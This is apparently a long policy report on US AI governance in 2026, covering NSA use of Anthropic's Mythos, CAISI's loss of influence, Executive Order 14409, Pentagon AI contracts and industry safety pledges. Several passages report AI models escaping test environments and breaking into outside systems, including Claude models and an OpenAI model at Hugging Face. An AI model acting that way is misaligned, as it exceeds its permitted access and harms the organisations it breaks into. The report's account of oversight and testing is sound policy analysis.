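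Businesses have patched their own code faster than the volunteers have. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with a model less capable than Mythos. Those companies had paid staff and could change their code without persuading anyone else. They and the volunteers worked under the same divided government, so division among agencies is unlikely to explain the difference in speed.

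Better coordination in Washington would not have helped much at this stage, because Anthropic could send reports and maintainers could release patches without an agency's permission. But hospitals, utilities and other users still have to install the patches, and neither count of fixes measures whether they do. CISA often advises these users on what is urgent, so its late access to Mythos may have done more harm at the installation stage, though there is no public estimate of how much.

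### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The White House launched the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It has no power to make companies fix the flaws. The June executive order had directed ONCD, the NSA, Homeland Security and CISA to help set up the clearinghouse, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

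When it launched Gold Eagle, the administration had not explained which agency would run the initiative from day to day, how it would protect sensitive information or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Brennan Center doubted that the Treasury, which understands threats to banks, had the expertise to lead the government's wider response to AI risks.

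Geller (2026) reported in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that, a month after Gold Eagle's launch, experts still thought the government's promises for it were exaggerated. They thought it could help organisations decide what to patch first, which would be valuable because few of the flaws seem to need urgent attention. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. But if Gold Eagle mainly passes on more reports, it will add to the maintainers' backlog.

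SC Media expected Anthropic to take part in Gold Eagle. The company would then be sharing findings with a programme that includes the Pentagon, which it was suing. Flaws in other people's software may be safe enough to share this way. But if Gold Eagle also asked developers about failures in their own models, it would need clear rules on what the Pentagon could do with the answers.

### Whether the designation was about security

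Critics of the designation can point out that the NSA was using Anthropic's most powerful model while the government argued in court that the company's tools endangered national security. The Pentagon's grace period for removing Anthropic's products would excuse keeping an old model for a while, but it hardly explains adopting a new one. On this view, the NSA's adoption of the model shows that officials never believed the risk was serious and were punishing Anthropic for refusing their terms.

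The Pentagon's defenders can reply that different uses carry different risks. If Anthropic withdrew Mythos, NSA analysts searching for flaws would go back to slower methods, whereas a commander who lost an AI system during an attack might lose soldiers. The NSA could also have thought Anthropic was an unreliable supplier but that ignoring Mythos would be more dangerous, especially if other countries would soon have similar models.

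This defence works better for the Pentagon's fear of interference during operations than for its fear of hidden backdoors. A backdoor would be a serious danger at the NSA because a compromised model could expose weaknesses in the agency's systems. The NSA may have isolated Mythos from anything sensitive. If it did not, its use of the model is hard to reconcile with a real fear of backdoors.

Officials also knew their efforts conflicted. According to Axios, some in the Pentagon still insisted that the military could not rely on Anthropic, while others in the administration wanted the dispute to end. This looks more like the bargaining in Allison's Model III than two offices following separate routines. Demand for Mythos gave Anthropic allies, but it did not persuade the Pentagon to lift its exclusion.

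The episode also did little to weaken the Pentagon's legal position. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion because Claude might not perform as the military needed, and the NSA can use Mythos to search for software flaws without contradicting that reasoning.

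## The contest over which agency tests frontier models

While NSA staff were using Mythos, other officials were arguing over whether the intelligence agencies should also test such models before release. Most of that testing had been the job of CAISI, a small Commerce Department centre that depends on developers' goodwill. By December 2026, the officials who favoured the intelligence agencies had largely won. Developers were still bringing their models and discoveries to the government, but the public was learning much less from its tests.

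### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed early-access agreements with the institute, though no law required them to. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called the agreements the first of their kind.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described it as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". People expected CAISI to work on speeding up AI instead of making AI safe, but it kept testing models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

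In April 2026 Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still being hired. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports instead that the White House removed Burns after four days, partly out of dislike of Anthropic. If the second account is right, hostility to one developer affected who ran the government's civilian testing for the whole industry.

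On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it now had access to models from five leading companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This let testers see what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

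Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government, but CAISI shared what it learned with other agencies. Their evaluators could join its tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, regularly gave feedback. The agreements also allowed for testing in classified settings. Developers therefore had to trust the other agencies whose staff took part, as well as CAISI.

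### The deleted announcement and the cancelled signing

A few days later, CAISI removed the announcement from its website. Gold reported for CNN in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had requested the removal because the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Staff received no explanation, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The companies apparently did not withdraw from their agreements, and CAISI kept testing.

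People involved in the dispute called it a "knife fight". Commerce wanted to keep testing under civilian control. ONCD, the White House cyber office, proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the spy agencies. A third group of officials, close to the industry, thought any regulation might slow American companies down. Mythos had just shown how well a model could hack, which strengthened the case of those who saw testing as intelligence work.

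Commerce officials argued that an intelligence centre would scare companies away from voluntary cooperation. They also thought other countries would see its tests as a way of turning AI into a weapon. Commerce had an interest in keeping the testing work, but its prediction about companies was specific enough to check against later events.

On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of the order a few hours before it was due. He told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried about competition with China, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. CyberScoop's sources described a voluntary arrangement that would have let the government study models for 90 days before public release and had the NSA carry out classified evaluations. The Next Web described the draft differently, reporting in one article that the 90-day review was mandatory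 and in another that the draft gave CAISI a formal mandate. The White House may have circulated several versions.

A former official who had seen a draft told CyberScoop that the government wanted more time with models because officials now felt ready to examine them on their own. In earlier tests, the former official said, companies had done "a lot of hand holding" and explained what they expected a model to do.

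### What Executive Order 14409 says

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register, divides the work as follows.

| Task | Who does it | Who is only consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark, or standard test, of models' hacking ability, and design the voluntary framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | ONCD, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Decide when a model counts as a covered frontier model | The NSA's director | The heads of ONCD and CISA, the science adviser and other Pentagon officials |
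| Select the trusted partners that get a model early | Developers together with the government | Nobody named |

The order does not mention CAISI, the agency with the most experience of testing developers' models. It gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role on the benchmark and the framework, and does not require the NSA's director to consult NIST about which models are covered. CAISI therefore had no decision to make, while Treasury, which had little experience of testing models, shared responsibility for designing the tests.

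The order is ambiguous about what the NSA director decides. It directs the three agencies to build the benchmark, set a threshold and share assessments with developers "as appropriate", then adds that "such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the director both set the standard and decide whether each model meets it. A June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) interprets it as also letting the director decide when to share assessments. On Budd's reading, a developer could submit a model and then depend on the NSA to learn the results.

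The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. If officials get the full 30 days and partners then have the model for another 60, officials will first see it 90 days before the public does, as in the draft that CyberScoop described. If partners have it for only two weeks, that lead shrinks to 44 days. The order sets no minimum for either stage and no method for counting the days if a developer skips the partners and releases a model directly to the public.

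The order states only that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, although people often describe it as banning such a system. Another section preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used its export-control powers against Anthropic's newest models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described this as effectively creating a licensing regime that could eventually reach other developers.

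### CAISI loses its voice

On 9 June *The Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing reviews of AI models while agencies carried out the order. The report, summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, the head of ONCD, as one of the officials responsible. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies, but some officials thought the order had given its job to a new group.

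Gold reported in August that the White House had also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and attending meetings between agencies. Fall was holding technical meetings in Washington in mid-June, so the ban either came after those meetings or had exceptions. CAISI was still not publishing its research in November, according to ABC News.

CAISI had little influence on the biggest decisions of the summer. Transformer reported that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models days before Commerce's order forced the company to take them offline, but that the results had little effect on what happened. According to Axios, the concerns about Anthropic's safeguards reached the government through Amazon, which took them to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing. Companies seem to have known which officials had influence, regardless of their formal responsibilities.

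*The Wall Street Journal* had called the June order a victory for both Bessent and Cairncross, but by 18 June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Allison's Model III describes this kind of bargaining, and CAISI had no one of similar rank to argue for it.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head and still held both jobs in November. Representative Ro Khanna had written to Lutnick in August asking why CAISI had no permanent director.

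CAISI's small budget was another weakness. It was usually $10 million a year, and a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, raised it to about $15 million in 2026. CAISI had roughly 30 staff, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding. Still, Transformer noted that many people thought CAISI had some of the best technical talent in Washington.

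### A secret framework and an agency that wants every model

The three lead agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that they had met the deadline and that officials were discussing next steps. The White House kept the document and the tests secret. Gold found that companies were confused about the details, including which kinds of model the government wanted to review.

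According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, the White House told major developers that the programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exclusion leaves a large gap, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

The NSA's ambitions went beyond the framework. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies the agency was talking to or claim that any had given it an unreleased model. "Access" could mean paying to use a model that runs on the company's computers, installing a copy in the NSA's own systems, or testing a model for weaknesses, and only the testing would be a safety check.

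It matters which agency tests the models because the NSA was also using them. *The New York Times* reported that the agency was trying out Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency that wants a model for hacking may welcome an ability that a safety tester would want the developer to limit. Decisions elsewhere in the government could also disrupt the NSA's use of the models. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during the Commerce Department's export-control dispute with Anthropic.

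Meanwhile, the White House was deciding which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Constantin (2026) reported in July in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. The June order had described developers and officials choosing trusted partners together. But the White House asked OpenAI to give its most advanced model only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI objected that this was not sustainable, and Anthropic thought the government had overreacted to the supposed danger of Anthropic's models. Both companies complied until the government relented and let them release the models widely.

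### Making Britain wait

In September ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Leading developers had voluntarily let the institute test models before release. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. A senior official gave *Politico* a second reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the request was existing policy for every new frontier model.

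Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, which it announced was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The company was working with the government to offer it to more partners, including foreign ones. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had twice in a month not submitted a model to the British. OpenAI declined to comment on the request.

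Anthropic had good reason to take a request from ONCD seriously, because three months earlier Commerce had ordered the company to keep its newest models from all foreign nationals. It would therefore be unfair to treat the episode simply as Anthropic going back on its cooperation with Britain. The case shows that one government can reduce what a developer shares with another, even when the developer would otherwise be willing to share it.

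The delay may have done some harm. Transformer noted that the system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found problems that the companies could not publish, so the cards are an imperfect way to compare the two. Still, a second independent tester is useful even if the British institute is good at finding flaws.

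The administration reversed the request within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed an 11 October report that developers could again give the British early access without displeasing the administration.

### The intelligence director takes charge

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), he had also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". That order probably explains why CAISI changed its name that autumn.

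Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the task force. In the spring, ONCD had proposed a testing centre under the Director's office. The appointment was not exactly what ONCD had proposed, but it gave the official who oversees the spy agencies the leading role in AI policy. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, thought the NSA's hidden work on AI safety had almost certainly influenced the choice.

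On 9 October the task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The June order had no channel for such reports. Congress had not passed a general AI law to back the requirement, so it depended on developers' willingness to comply or on agencies' existing powers.

CISA seems to have lost influence. The June order made it one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark, but Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that it had been missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. Those companies need to know what a new model can do to their systems, and CISA usually tells them.

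Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might soften CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought that being close to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both effects are possible, but an informal arrangement makes it hard for outsiders to know who has changed a finding.

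### More for officials, less for the public

The clearest example of developers sharing more involved mathematics. Starting in the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems related to breaking encryption. VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it, though it is unclear whether all of them did.

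The matter stayed secret for months, until the NSA issued a public warning in early December, sooner than the companies had expected. The agency then issued guidelines for businesses. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said jointly that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They added that there was no immediate threat and that newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers were not affected.

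This episode counts against Commerce's prediction that companies would avoid the intelligence agencies. Companies gave the NSA, a codebreaking agency, some of their most sensitive information, even though its parent department was still excluding Anthropic. The NSA could have tried to keep the weaknesses secret and exploit them, as many people suspect it did with Dual_EC. It warned the public instead, though only after knowing about the work for some time.

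But the companies also told CAISI, so they were not choosing the NSA over a civilian agency. The weaknesses, like the software flaws that Mythos found, were also in other people's technology, and those are safer for a developer to report than its own failures.

What the government received and what the public received moved in different directions during 2026.

| Information | Sharing with the government | Sharing with the public |
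|---|---|---|
| Models before release | CAISI's agreements grew from two companies to five | Developers decided what to disclose |
| CAISI's test results | Continued inside the government | Stopped in June |
| Rules for testing covered models | Finished in August | Secret |
| Hacking by developers' own AI agents | The task force demanded incident reports from October | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases over the summer |
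| Progress on breaking encryption | Private reports from the summer | Warning and joint statement in December |

The public mainly lost access to the government's own assessments. Developers kept publishing system cards and admitted several embarrassing incidents, but readers had fewer ways to check those accounts against official tests. CAISI's publications page was empty, so someone who looked only there might conclude that cooperation had collapsed, while someone with a security clearance could conclude the opposite.

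Developers may have kept cooperating with CAISI because refusing looked dangerous, so their cooperation does not prove that they were happy with the arrangement. By the summer they knew that Commerce could take a model off the market. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and described the NSA's scrutiny as "like a secret regulatory regime". Outsiders cannot tell how much a company leaves out when it submits a model under that pressure.

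OpenAI tried to influence who would do the testing. In early June, days before the publication halt became public, it asked policymakers to strengthen CAISI with more money and support. Much of the industry agreed that CAISI was the natural body to deal with because of its technical knowledge and existing agreements. The companies also had a self-interested reason to like it, since CAISI cannot block a release. But OpenAI would have had little reason to ask for a better-funded tester if it only wanted weak oversight.

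### Whether the tests should be secret

One argument for secrecy is that people could misuse the details of the tests. A detailed report on how a model broke into a computer could help someone else do it. If the government published its threshold, a developer could train a model to score just below it, and foreign spies would learn which hacking skills American officials most feared. Some tests also require classified information. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government could properly measure whether a model knows such information and might leak it. Adler saw this as a reason to make more use of CAISI.

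Central control has its own advantages. A developer that deals with one office knows whose instructions matter, and fewer people handle its secrets. In an emergency, such as a sudden advance in breaking encryption, the NSA has the staff and expertise to act on what it learns. VandeHei thought it was the only federal agency that could both thoroughly test the leading models and handle such a crisis. Some of Gold's sources argued instead that only CAISI had the right staff for testing and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would get in the way. The agencies' different strengths are an argument for using both.

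Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made roughly that argument in June. He wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, praising the NSA's expertise and supporting the administration's efforts to protect critical infrastructure. But he asked them to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI's reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

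The DeepSeek example shows a weakness in the blanket halt. Warning businesses that a foreign model is easy to hijack reveals little about what American models can do. The worry about helping hackers is also a better reason to edit reports than to stop publishing them. CAISI could have published its general conclusions and withheld the technical details, much as researchers do when they find a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet.

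The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objected that the NSA both writes the standard and applies it, so no qualified outsider could notice if the benchmark were badly designed. The Federation proposed that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres already have secure facilities and cybersecurity staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government officials would still make the final decision.

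That would give the NSA a check on its technical mistakes but a weaker one on its motives, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which sponsors the centres that the federation named. The Pentagon was excluding Anthropic from its contracts, so the company might not have been much reassured by an assessor that the same department chose.

The federation also proposed that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, after consulting the NSA and CISA. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to any company that has to defend its systems, and the order does not specify how the government will decide who gets it. Publishing the criteria would let a rural hospital or a small bank see whether it qualified, without revealing anything about how the NSA tests models.

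## Contract terms and safety pledges after the blacklisting

Within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. Most of the terms are secret, but the published ones suggest what the Pentagon would accept from a supplier it wanted to keep. That year, developers also rewrote their general safety promises, and states began turning some of them into legal requirements.

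### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI published part of its contract the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give. The company also listed three "red lines", or uses it would not allow: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

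The contract ties these limits to existing rules. OpenAI's models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the clause does not prohibit this use where none of them requires it. OpenAI responded that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, and that a looser policy later would not change what the Pentagon may do. The published wording supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, because the contract cites that directive by date.

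On 2 March the two sides added a clause under which the Pentagon may not "intentionally" use the system to spy on Americans in the United States. It covers personal data that the government buys from companies, one of the gaps in existing law that worried critics of the "all lawful uses" wording. The word "intentionally" could still allow incidental surveillance.

The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the services of OpenAI, the favoured supplier, without a new agreement. By April, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos.

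OpenAI relies more on technical control than on these clauses. It runs the models only in the cloud, chooses their safeguards, and has security-cleared staff involved in their use. OpenAI argued that this gave its deal more guardrails than Anthropic's. It was probably right about enforcement, since Anthropic had no technical means of holding the military to its restrictions.

Pentagon officials feared that a supplier might alter or disable a model during an operation, but OpenAI has kept more power to do that than Anthropic had. This makes the Pentagon's case against Anthropic harder to follow. The Pentagon may have cared more about who decides which lawful uses to allow than about the technical risk. OpenAI's contract concedes that decision to the Pentagon, though OpenAI kept its limits in software.

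OpenAI told the government that it opposed designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and asked it to offer every developer the same terms.

### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

Google amended an existing contract in late April to put its Gemini models on classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. The contract is classified, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes, so its terms are known only from press reports that trace back to *The Information*, a technology news site.

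Google reportedly has a weaker position than OpenAI. Its contract states that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But it gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, whereas OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its own.

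Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies on 1 May and added Oracle a few hours later. According to the German broadcaster DW, the department described the permitted use as "lawful operational use".

| Supplier | Permitted use | Stated limits | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | OpenAI |
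| Google (as reported) | "Any lawful government purpose" | Should not serve domestic mass surveillance, or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Google, which must adjust them at the government's request |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI), Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Reflection | "Lawful operational use" | Not public | Not public |

In a July letter, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses records that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the military had wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that the phrase was not in the contract it finally signed, according to Direct Message News' *The Pentagon asked OpenAI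 for 'minimal refusal rates' in a $200M contract* (2026). Even so, such a request indicates what a customer will push for when the contract comes up for renewal.

In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi called "all lawful use" highly unusual language when the Pentagon demanded it from Anthropic. By May, similar wording was the norm for the Pentagon's classified AI suppliers. The blacklisting may have contributed, since every supplier had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. But Hegseth had ordered in January that all AI contracts include such language, and some companies may never have objected to it.

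Suppliers can also set limits by choosing which projects to join. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It did not need a contract clause to leave, and the Pentagon is not known to have punished it. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to their chief executive opposing the April deal, so a company that avoids a dispute with its customer by accepting broad terms may face one with its staff.

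### A clause for civilian agencies

In March, the GSA, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed similar wording. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have gone into every GSA contract for AI.

According to the law firm Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the clause would have required contractors to give the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have overridden any conflicting commercial terms, including a vendor's safety policies. A small company that sold a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs would have had to vouch for the developer whose model it used, although it had no power to negotiate with that developer.

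GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revised draft dropped the sweeping licence and let contractors keep trade secrets out of the documents they hand over. It also required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause, and it replaced a ban on foreign AI components with a preference for American models.

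The June version was a proposal open for comment, so the duties described in the law firm Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) would apply only if GSA finalised it. If GSA keeps the revised wording, a developer could sell the same model to a civilian agency with its usage policy intact and to the Pentagon without that policy.

The Pentagon has also added demands about how models answer questions. In October it issued guidance to its buyers on the president's directives about "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A developer could therefore face government pressure over how it trains its model even if it lets the Pentagon use the model for any lawful purpose.

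### OpenAI as supplier and defendant

While OpenAI was supplying the Pentagon, Florida sued it in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

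OpenAI disclosed more about its failures during 2026, including tests in which its models broke into outside systems. The lawsuits may not be the reason, because Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures and the nine states were not suing either company in those lawsuits. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four incidents that Anthropic reported, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems. The developers may also have disclosed the break-ins because the victims could have done so first.

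The disclosures concerned a different subject from the state suits. The states want to know what OpenAI understood about ChatGPT's effects on vulnerable users. A report about a model hacking a company does not help them much, and neither does the accord OpenAI signed in September, whose controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and whether models behave as intended.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a new class action in San Francisco accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer-crime law. The suit concerns a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and alleges that the autonomy of OpenAI's model is no defence. The lawsuit gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to review everything the company publishes about the break-in.

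Journalists, rather than the company, revealed some of the most damaging information. In late September *The New York Times* reported, citing internal emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about security months before the break-ins. A plaintiff would want such records, and a developer would be reluctant to give them to a regulator. There is no good evidence that the state suits made OpenAI more open or more secretive. The eight-state suit was less than two months old in early December, too soon to expect much change.

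Companies preparing to sell shares have a separate reason to disclose, because investors can sue over risks that a company hid. Anthropic's prospectus, which leaked in September, warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its products and, as Basu reported, of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Officials learn little about any particular model from such warnings, because companies write them to protect themselves.

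### Safety frameworks before and after February

Most frontier developers publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. It released a third version on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
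| Before training or releasing a more dangerous model | Safeguards for that level of danger had to be ready, or Anthropic would pause | No automatic pause; Anthropic would consider delay mainly if it led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe |
| Measures that need the whole industry | Part of Anthropic's own commitments | A separate list of recommendations |
| Reporting | Reports tied to particular models | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

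Anthropic said it made the change because tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and because governments had acted more slowly than it hoped when it wrote the first policy. It also thought one company could not achieve the strongest safeguards alone. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors carried on would not help anyone.

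The timing is weak evidence that Anthropic gave up a promise to please the Pentagon. Anthropic did not mention the Pentagon in its stated reasons, and the policy did not deal with the two uses that the Pentagon wanted. A revision of this size had probably been in preparation for some time. Two days after publishing it, Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, which suggests that the company was not trying to placate him.

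Competition explains the change better, because Anthropic's rivals had made their own promises conditional before the blacklisting. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that one developer's precautions are worth much less if others do not adopt them.

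Even so, Anthropic weakened the most demanding promise in its policy, though it did so openly and gave its reasons. A promise to pause is most valuable when pausing is hardest, and Anthropic withdrew this one as pausing was becoming harder. The new risk reports may partly make up for the loss, since they give outsiders something to examine more often than the old policy did.

### The September accord

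The accord that Trump and six technology leaders signed on 29 September is titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording, which commits each company to four steps:

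1. Set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and afterwards, and that keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls.
4. Appoint an independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

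This structure resembles how large companies check their accounts. An auditor can be useful even without legal force, because directors who have received a written warning find it harder to claim ignorance. But the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four steps requires the company to show them to the government or the public. The accord also lets each company decide how much risk to accept.

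Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no one announced a way to enforce it. The companies had already adopted or promised some of its steps, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objected that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

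The accord also covers only four of the eight companies cleared for the Pentagon's classified networks. It includes SpaceX (through xAI), OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, but Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection have not signed.

### The missing monitor

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton. Its other named members were FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Emil Michael of the Pentagon, and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Trump did not describe the task force as the accord's monitor.

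It has since taken on part of that role. On 3 December its leaders met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines, which Stan (2026) listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
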